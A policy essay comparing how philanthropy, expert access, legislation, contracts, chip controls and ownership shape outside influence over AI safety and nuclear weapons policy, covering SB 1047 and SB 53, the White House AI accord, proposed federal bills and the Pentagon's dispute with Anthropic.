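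Election money can also influence legislators without winning seats, if they fear it will be used against them. Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency, after the industry spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the cryptocurrency groups, and the same may be true of the AI networks. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and its donors can easily give more.

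Weapons contractors lobby too, though probably with fewer people. Tanglis and O'Grady calculate that AI would have ranked fourth among all lobbying issues in 2025, ahead of defence, which includes much more than nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose because lobbyists choose "defence" from a list, while the AI figure comes from searching what they wrote. The number of lobbyists is also a poor measure of power when contractors are defending programmes that presidents of both parties have supported.

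The American government is the greater obstacle to smaller arsenals. Toma contrasts the philanthropic budget with the $63.4 billion the government spends each year, and argues that private donors have to act as a check on it. Most of the government's money goes to weapons, so it doesn't make nuclear risk reduction less neglected. If anything, it makes the work harder, and that belongs under tractability, as AI lobbying does.

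### Donors who own AI companies

Much of the new money for AI safety depends on the success of the companies it is meant to make safer. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Anthropic went public in November. If the new donors gave away 10% of those assets each year, they would give $37 billion a year.

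If 5% of that sum went to AI safety, the field would receive another $1.85 billion a year, about as much as all its present funders are expected to give in 2026. If 1% went to nuclear policy, that field would receive $370 million, more than ten times its present budget. A donor choosing now should consider what later donors will do, and people who made their money in AI will probably give mostly to AI.

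The money could also disappear. Nuclear policy has already lost one promised source of funds because a cryptocurrency exchange failed, and a foundation that holds mostly AI shares would lose much of its wealth if they fell by half. Such a fall might come because AI was progressing more slowly than investors had hoped, in which case some of the safety work would be less urgent. But grantees would still lose staff, who would be hard to replace if progress picked up again.

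Another worry is independence, since people whose fortunes are in Anthropic shares may not want to pay for a campaign to slow Anthropic down, even if they sincerely care about safety. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from a Facebook fortune, but it is popular with Anthropic executives and expects to receive some of their wealth. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

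Some funders have made rules about financial conflicts of interest. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants don't affect its own finances. The rule doesn't cover the fortunes of the people who give to it. Astralis goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. If the coming wave of donations is as big as Ransohoff expects, few of the largest funders in Manifund's list could afford to refuse such money. A donor with no stake in AI may therefore find campaigns to restrain the companies much more neglected than AI safety as a whole.

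## How far governments listen to outside experts

Money and staff achieve little in either field unless officials listen to the experts whom donors support. Outsiders can reach officials in several ways, each with different requirements.

| Way in | What an outsider needs | What the outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | An invitation, usually earned by a senior post or academic reputation | A report that officials have asked for |
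| Staff post or fellowship | An office willing to take the person, and for a fellowship someone to pay the salary | Daily contact with the people who draft laws and rules |
| Commissioned research | A contract, and for much nuclear work a security clearance | Access to data that the public can't see |
| Testimony | An invitation from a committee | A short hearing and a place in the public record |
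| Unofficial diplomacy | Foreign counterparts who trust the host, and money for repeated meetings | A chance to try out ideas on people close to another government |

Newcomers rarely start by testifying, because committees tend to invite people who already have a title. Studies by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, are easier for a specialist to join. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists a 2025 report on AI in biotechnology and a more recent rapid consultation on cybersecurity. A biologist with no contacts in Washington could have contributed to the biotechnology report, but only on the questions the Academies had agreed to study.

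### Clearances and war plans

A government agency or contractor must sponsor anyone who seeks an American security clearance, and investigators then look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and past. Even someone with a clearance may see a secret document only if their job requires it. Information about weapons design has its own clearances.

Few people see the nuclear war plans. For decades the military planners in Omaha kept targeting details even from civilian officials in the Pentagon, which helps explain why the duplication Franklin Miller found had lasted so long. An outsider who proposes cutting the arsenal by a third can't check which targets the cut would leave uncovered, so an official can dismiss the proposal as uninformed. An expert with a clearance can check, but must submit related writing for review before publishing it, and the government can withdraw the clearance,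 as it did with Oppenheimer.

Some outside experts contribute to nuclear policy debates without access to classified information. In 2021, two groups of researchers found more than 200 new Chinese missile silos in commercial satellite images. American intelligence agencies probably knew about the silos already, but the discovery let people outside those agencies join the debate about how to respond.

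### JASON

Through a group of scientists called JASON, some academics have clearance to see secret information without being government employees. The physicist John Wheeler had the idea in the late 1950s, and Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) describes his plan as a few dozen top academics giving the government blunt advice. Most members keep their university jobs, and the members choose new ones themselves. They work mainly in the summer, on questions that agencies pay them to answer.

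JASON has sometimes given the government advice it may not have wanted. According to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, members grew alarmed in 1967 when war games indicated that nuclear weapons might help in Vietnam, and one member heard a senior officer suggest using a nuclear weapon from time to time. Four members then wrote a study arguing that nuclear weapons would do the United States more harm than good there, but the study's effect is unknown.

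The evidence that outside experts influenced policy is stronger for nuclear testing. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) cites a 2006 book that credits JASON with a major role in the push to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In August 1995 a JASON study concluded that the United States could keep its existing warheads reliable without explosive tests, and President Clinton endorsed a complete ban the same month. The study answered the main technical objection to a ban, though Clinton had other advisers too.

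The Pentagon ended its contract with JASON in 2019. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) saw this as part of a wider trend, since the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee. Members of Congress from both parties protested, and the National Nuclear Security Administration gave JASON a short contract. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reports that the contract was worth $5 million and covered three studies, including a classified one on how the plutonium in warheads ages. The agency later extended it for up to a year while the Pentagon tried to revive the old arrangement.

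JASON admits people who have never held office, but only if they are distinguished scientists. It is also better suited to judging whether a warhead will work than whether the country needs it.

### The Strategic Posture Commission

Congress created a 12-member commission to review American nuclear policy more broadly, and it met from July 2022 to August 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture*. Its chair, Madelyn Creedon, had been second in command at the National Nuclear Security Administration, and its vice chair, Jon Kyl, had been a Republican senator. All 12 members, including Miller, had worked in the executive branch, the armed forces or Congress.

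The Strategic Posture Commission had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Its members agreed unanimously that the United States was unprepared to face Russia and China as two nuclear peers, according to Global Security Review's *Understanding the Strategic Posture Commission Report*. *The Strategic Posture Commission’s Amazing Trip Back to the Future* (Mauroni, 2023) counts 81 recommendations by the commission. These included strengthening the nuclear forces available for a regional war, which Elbridge Colby also favoured when he described the Pentagon's review in 2026. The House Armed Services Committee invited Creedon and Kyl to testify.

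Officials clearly took this advice seriously, but the people giving it were outsiders only because they were between government jobs. A commission that needs bipartisan agreement also has little room for unusual proposals. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, signed the commission's report along with strong supporters of a larger arsenal. Donors could still have influenced the commission indirectly, because they fund some of the think tank jobs that former officials often take while out of government. But that route favours ideas that former officials are willing to adopt.

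### Unofficial talks between states

Track II talks bring together people outside government, including some former officials. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials also attend in a personal capacity. Longview pays for both.

In March 2024, American and Chinese participants met in Shanghai for their first Track II talks on nuclear weapons in five years. The Chinese participants said China could win a war over Taiwan without threatening to use nuclear weapons. This was useful to hear while the two governments were barely discussing nuclear weapons, but the Americans couldn't tell whether China's leaders agreed. Former officials and retired officers are valuable in such meetings because they are more likely to know what their government thinks and to be listened to when they report back. A younger expert can take part, but usually needs an invitation from an institution that has spent years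 building trust with the other side.

Track 1.5 and Track II meetings could work for AI too. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, suggests inviting AI company staff to them. That makes sense, because company staff know things about the technology that neither government does. Attending would also give companies another channel to officials.

### Governments hire AI researchers

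Britain provides the best evidence that AI policy was open to newcomers. In 2023 the government set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Two months earlier he had published an essay urging companies to slow the race to build what he called God-like AI. When Hogarth arrived, the taskforce had only one researcher with experience of frontier AI.

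He recruited academics such as Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge, and the taskforce hired small outside groups to help with its tests. One of them, Apollo Research, was only a few months old. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI, later took senior posts there. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 and narrowed its work to security risks, but it kept many of its researchers and continued to test models.

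An expert could hardly enter nuclear policy this way, because governments don't hire critics of nuclear weapons to build new weapons agencies within a few months. But the institute's staff needed the companies' cooperation. By April 2024, several leading companies had not given the institute access to new models before release, although they had supported the idea at a summit the previous autumn.

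The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded a safety nonprofit, became its head of AI safety. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release.

The US government's welcome of outside experts did not last. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on foreign models. In October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI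 adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it.

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was briefly the centre's director in April 2026 and may have lost the job because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The accounts don't contradict each other, because Mitchell doesn't explain why the department changed its mind. Fall resigned after three months, and the head of the standards agency took over as acting director.

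The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Even by the cautious estimate, AI safety donors will give about 100 times that $10 million this year. So Washington still lacks expertise that outsiders could supply, but it may not accept help from people it distrusts.

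### Fellows in Congress

Fellowships let congressional offices and agencies that are short of money bring in technical experts at little or no cost. A nonprofit pays each expert's salary for a year or so. The Horizon Institute for Public Service began placing AI and biosecurity fellows this way with money from Open Philanthropy.

In October 2023 the news site Politico described Horizon's fellows as part of a billionaire-backed network. Critics feared the fellows would steer Congress's attention towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination, and would favour licensing rules that only the biggest companies could satisfy. Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows' policy work. Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies had helped pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress, run by a scientific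 society.

The critics had a point about both programmes, since a programme can select fellows who already share a donor's priorities without the donor instructing them. But nobody has shown that Horizon's fellows caused any particular bill to pass or fail, so the programme's influence may be smaller than both its critics and its donors think. Because of the backlash, an office that took a fellow to gain expertise may now have to defend the fellow's funding.

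### Who advises the White House

In October 2026 Trump appointed four officials to lead an AI task force he called the Super Intelligence Force. They are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no legal authority. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to finish its work.

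Its leaders disagree with some of their colleagues about what to recommend. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that rules would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor, who used to work in venture capital, told Curi that he would first consult the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries. He also expected the group to stay in close touch with AI companies, but didn't mention nonprofits.

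*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force used its first meeting to request a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. The council's members are volunteers from outside the federal government, so this is formally outside advice, but few of them are academics. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that only one of the 13 members named in March came from a university. In Trump's first term, academics held 8 of the 15 seats. Most of the new members are current or former chief executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Marc Andreessen, one of the main donors to Leading the Future, is also a member. The council can have up to 24 members, so the balance could still change.

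A well-placed adviser can also act without a committee. In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI security hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks objected, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House had already invited company executives to the ceremony. Sacks had by then given up his post as AI adviser, though the White House had named him co-chair of the science council in March. Trump signed a new version on June 2. BGR considers it scaled back, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the earlier draft nearly identical, so it is unclear how much the intervention changed besides the date.

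### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State governments have been easier for safety advocates to reach. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The final version would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, to keep the ability to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors every year.

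Companies won changes to the bill before the final vote. Anthropic asked for amendments, and in August Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, and the legislature passed it by large majorities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used and that smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

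On the same day, Newsom sought advice from experts he had chosen himself. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist with an AI start-up, had publicly opposed the bill. Jennifer Chayes was a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank long active in nuclear policy. None of them represented the bill's sponsors, but their final report, in June 2025, supported more disclosure, reporting of dangerous incidents, whistleblower protection and outside testing.

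That January, Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, which included whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing. In July he added disclosure rules that drew on the experts' report. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | Governor's experts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Favoured more disclosure | Required, and the largest developers must follow it |
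| Reports of dangerous incidents | Within 72 hours | Recommended | Usually within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Recommended | Yes, mainly for staff who deal with safety risks |
| Outside audits | Every year | Favoured outside assessment | None |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No recommendation | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No recommendation | None |

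SB 53 kept most of the rules about information, but not the rules that could have stopped a release or made a company pay for a disaster. A summer version would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September while companies were lobbying over the bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a frontier company.

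Safety advocates still deserve much of the credit. Without SB 1047, Newsom would have had little reason to appoint the experts, whose support made it easier for him to sign the second bill. Companies had already promised to publish safety plans, but California made the largest ones follow the plans they publish. A nonprofit with a small staff achieved this in about 20 months, which would be very fast in nuclear policy. However, the second bill left out the part of SB 1047 that companies disliked most.

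### Who has the models and the data

Governments' lack of expertise gives outsiders an opening to influence AI policy that they rarely have in nuclear policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and nonprofits. Participants repeatedly observed that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that grades AI companies, helped organise and paid for the meeting. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Don Bacon contributed their views, so a donor can evidently get legislators' attention by funding a workshop.

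An official who needs to know what an unreleased AI model can do has to ask the company that built it. The company has the model, its own test results and records of how people use its products, and it can choose which results to mention. In nuclear policy, the government holds the secrets and contractors work to its orders, so officials depend much less on what contractors decide to tell them.

Independent AI researchers have an advantage over their nuclear counterparts because they can test a model once it is on sale, while nobody outside government can test a warhead. Such testing has helped small groups find dangerous behaviour that companies had missed or not reported. It doesn't help with models that companies use only internally, or with decisions made before release.

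A government testing agency could reduce the companies' advantage by publishing what it finds. But in June 2026, reports emerged that the administration had told the American centre to stop publishing. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House that publishing such findings benefits the whole field of AI research, and asked it to let the centre publish where possible. He cited the centre's public reports on Chinese models, which had warned businesses about security flaws. By November the centre still wasn't publishing.

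The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also makes some testing secret. It calls for a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The agencies share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so independent researchers may learn nothing, although a company that takes part will at least know what its own model did.

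Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into power stations would help attackers. But it means that AI experts will increasingly need a security clearance and an agency that wants their work, as nuclear experts long have. Company staff will get these more easily than campaigners will, because agencies need the companies' help to run the tests.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the US AI testing centre's senior officials to the White House. Some critics fear that political staff will alter or withhold inconvenient results, while others think the centre will gain influence and perhaps money, and both could happen. The move makes personal access to a few White House officials more important for outsiders, and a new president could replace all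 of those officials.

Nuclear advisers have more protection from such changes. After the Pentagon dropped JASON, the group kept working because another agency wanted its advice and members of Congress from both parties defended it. The AI centre has fewer defenders, although Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make it permanent by law. Donors who expect more secrecy could support that effort and help young AI researchers into government jobs where they can get clearances. Donors could also press for an AI equivalent of JASON, whose members would see classified test results but keep their university posts. It would need agency funding and rules against members holding shares in the companies whose models they assess.

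## How far states have taken control of AI

AI experts will need clearances and official sponsors, as nuclear experts do, only where governments control the work. A government can control AI by imposing legally binding oversight on companies, setting conditions as a customer, deciding who gets scarce supplies such as chips, or owning the companies. Of these methods, the American government has gone furthest with contracts and control of supplies.

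| Form of control | What Washington has done by December 2026 | What it hasn't done |
|---|---|---|
| Binding oversight | Agreed voluntary safety promises, with dates | Passed a law on the safety of frontier models |
| Contracts and supply | Shut one frontier company out of defence work and restricted chip exports | Told a company which models to train |
| Ownership | Discussed public stakes in AI companies | Taken a known stake in a frontier AI company |

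Companies still decide what to train and when to release it, since no federal law makes them wait for approval. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves decided on this year's pauses. The government compares AI to the Manhattan Project but has left these decisions to the companies, which anyone who expects a state takeover soon has to explain. This may be because it has seldom disagreed with them, but it reacted very strongly when it disagreed with Anthropic over military uses.

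### The White House Accord

The closest thing to national oversight is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, Vice President Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

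On December 3, the companies and the leaders of the White House's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Each company has until December 31 to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadline for board reviews is also in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

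The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and they will choose and pay those auditors themselves. Listed companies also pay their financial auditors, but Congress created a board to inspect those auditors after the Enron scandal, and no similar body inspects AI auditors.

Still, the dates make the accord easier to check than the Seoul commitments were. On January 1, a reporter can ask each company for its auditor's name. A false answer might be illegal, because the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive the public.

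The accord gives outsiders an opening for the next two months. Few organisations know how to test a frontier model, and a nonprofit that does could bid for the audits or send the task force a draft standard. A donor could pay for the audit so that the auditor doesn't rely on the company for money. But an auditor who sees unreleased models will almost certainly have to keep the details secret, so this access may not help other campaigners.

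### Bills in Congress and the European law

Congress could turn the promises into law but has been slow to do so. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed six principles for governing frontier AI, which are not yet a bill.

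Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with co-sponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, which are meant to avoid differing state rules. One co-sponsor, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, has since produced a revised version.

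On December 4, the news site Transformer covered three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Trahan's revision, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's rules would remain in force.

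Trahan's version sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would not apply until about July 2028.

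Any of these laws would give outsiders new ways to exert influence. A regulator that can block a model needs evidence, which independent testers could supply. Evaluators inside companies would need skills that nonprofits already teach. Liability would let injured people sue, and donors could pay their lawyers. Campaigners, who can now only ask a company to be careful, could demand that the regulator use its powers.

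Regulation would also give companies new ways to resist. A developer could go straight to court if the regulator blocked its model, while a campaign group that objected to an approval would first have to show that the decision harmed it specifically. Companies might also stop agreeing to safety requests that went beyond the law. Still, regulation looks more likely to increase outsiders' influence than to reduce it, provided the regulator works in public.

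The European Union has the most experience regulating AI. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine those developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal kept the core duties for developers of the most capable models.

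Independent academics, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of a code of practice on how companies can comply with the rules, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. A panel of independent scientists can also formally warn the Commission about a dangerous model. Companies lobbied over the code, and Meta refused to sign it. But a researcher with no government post could affect the text of rules that apply to every large developer selling in Europe, which would be extraordinary in nuclear policy.

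### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

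In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms or be labelled a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier it fears could sabotage or spy on its systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

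On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. He then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum said Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after delivery, a claim the government had since dropped. Lin struck down one designation, the government-wide ban, and the order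 to contractors, but said the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation on September 25, ruling two to one that the Pentagon had acted reasonably (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and worried that an overly restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

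On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split panel and a conflicting decision elsewhere make his forecast plausible.

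### What contracts do to outside influence

Anthropic's two limits on military use are the kind of promise campaigners often seek, and the company says being designated a supply risk cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That is far more than the original contract was worth, and other companies will have noticed. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Hegseth told the company that its rivals had never raised such concerns. If a large customer can impose losses on this scale, few boycotts could put as much pressure on a company.

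The dispute also shows that a campaigner who persuades a company to forbid some military use may never find out whether the armed forces comply, and the company may not either. Anthropic's military restrictions existed only in writing. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Nuclear experts have long faced the same problem with war plans.

However, the dispute led to a lawsuit that made internal emails and the Pentagon's reasoning public and let outsiders argue before judges. Outsiders rarely have this kind of access to war plans. Clearinghouse lists briefs for Anthropic from civil liberties groups, 149 former judges, retired officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting for themselves. Investors also backed the company, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation, a charitable donor. A foundation or an academic could take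 part in the case by paying for a lawyer's time.

It isn't clear that the briefs changed anything, since the side that nearly all of them supported lost in Washington. The same court had deferred to the military in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the supply of AI during an active conflict. Courts may be least willing to help outsiders when the military stakes are highest.

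The only brief for the government came from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which argues that a supplier shouldn't hold a private veto over lawful military operations. The argument is serious, because an outsider who gets a company to restrict the armed forces bypasses officials whom voters can remove. But it only justifies letting the Pentagon buy elsewhere, which Lin accepted, and not stopping contractors from buying Claude for civilian work.

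The government has also had trouble doing without Anthropic. Soon after blacklisting the company, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with it, and by August the government was discussing sensitive work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. A supplier that the state needs keeps some power to refuse, more than a nuclear contractor that builds to order. But Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum against it, now helps lead the White House's AI task force, so Anthropic may feel less free to treat the accord's deadlines as voluntary than the text suggests.

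### Control through chips

The US government has more control over who gets advanced chips than over what American companies do with them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had gained access to Nvidia's chips through data centres abroad, without importing them. In early December Congress was also considering stricter controls in the annual defence bill.

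Outsiders have influenced chip policy before. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Its researchers published detailed proposals for restricting chips and the machines that make them, and several joined the Biden administration, which imposed sweeping controls in October 2022. Security officials had their own reasons to want controls, so the center was not solely responsible for them. But as with Nunn–Lugar, donors paid for expertise before officials urgently needed it.

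The public has little formal say in these rules. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, and the Commerce Department issued the November rule as an interim final rule, which can take effect before officials consider comments. An expert who knows the right officials there can influence the rules, but a campaign group that relies on petitions and lawsuits probably can't. Nvidia and other chip companies, whose sales are at stake, have far better access than either.

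### Proposals for public ownership

Public ownership of AI companies became a serious subject in 2026, with support from people who agree on little else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, outlined a public wealth fund in April. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in the leading companies, as Lichtenberg reported. Altman later suggested that each leading company give the state 5% of its shares, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Vance said Trump supported giving Americans a stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

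There is little sign of progress since then. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that, as of early July, the two had not discussed a government stake in the company. Still, the federal stakes in Intel and dozens of other companies show that the government is willing to own shares.

A 5% stake would give the government money but little control, unless the shares carried special rights. The U.S. government got such rights over U.S. Steel in 2025 through a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions. A government that owned AI shares would also gain from a higher share price, so its regulators might hesitate to delay a profitable model. The donors who hold shares in AI companies can't write the rules, but they have the same conflict of interest.

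Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill would change much more. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a seven-member commission that would vote half the shares of every large AI company and could block decisions that harmed the public. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

That arrangement could solve the biggest problem for campaigns against a single company, because rivals could not fill the gap if the same commission restrained all of them. Outsiders could lobby over the nominations and testify at the hearings, but they would lose the influence that comes from competition between companies. Employees who wanted a safer employer would find that every large company had the same owner, and campaigners who failed to persuade the commission would have few others to ask. Nuclear experts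 are in a similar position, because one government decides about a whole arsenal.

People disagree about whether public ownership would serve the public. Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) argues that critics of federal stakes overlook their benefits for civic life. David Sacks thinks ownership would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution has produced calls for political control. Most of those calls came to little, with nuclear technology an exception, which is a reason to doubt that a takeover of AI is inevitable. The effect on outsiders would depend mostly on whether the owner keeps its decisions secret, so none of these arguments settles it.

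### Who can influence China's developers

China's AI companies answer to the state more than American ones do, but the state doesn't run them. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a listed company that makes its own commercial decisions. Since August 2023, however, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service that could sway public opinion. The Chinese government can therefore keep a model off its home market, which the US government has no power to do. It has used this power mainly to police political content, which does little to prevent a catastrophe.

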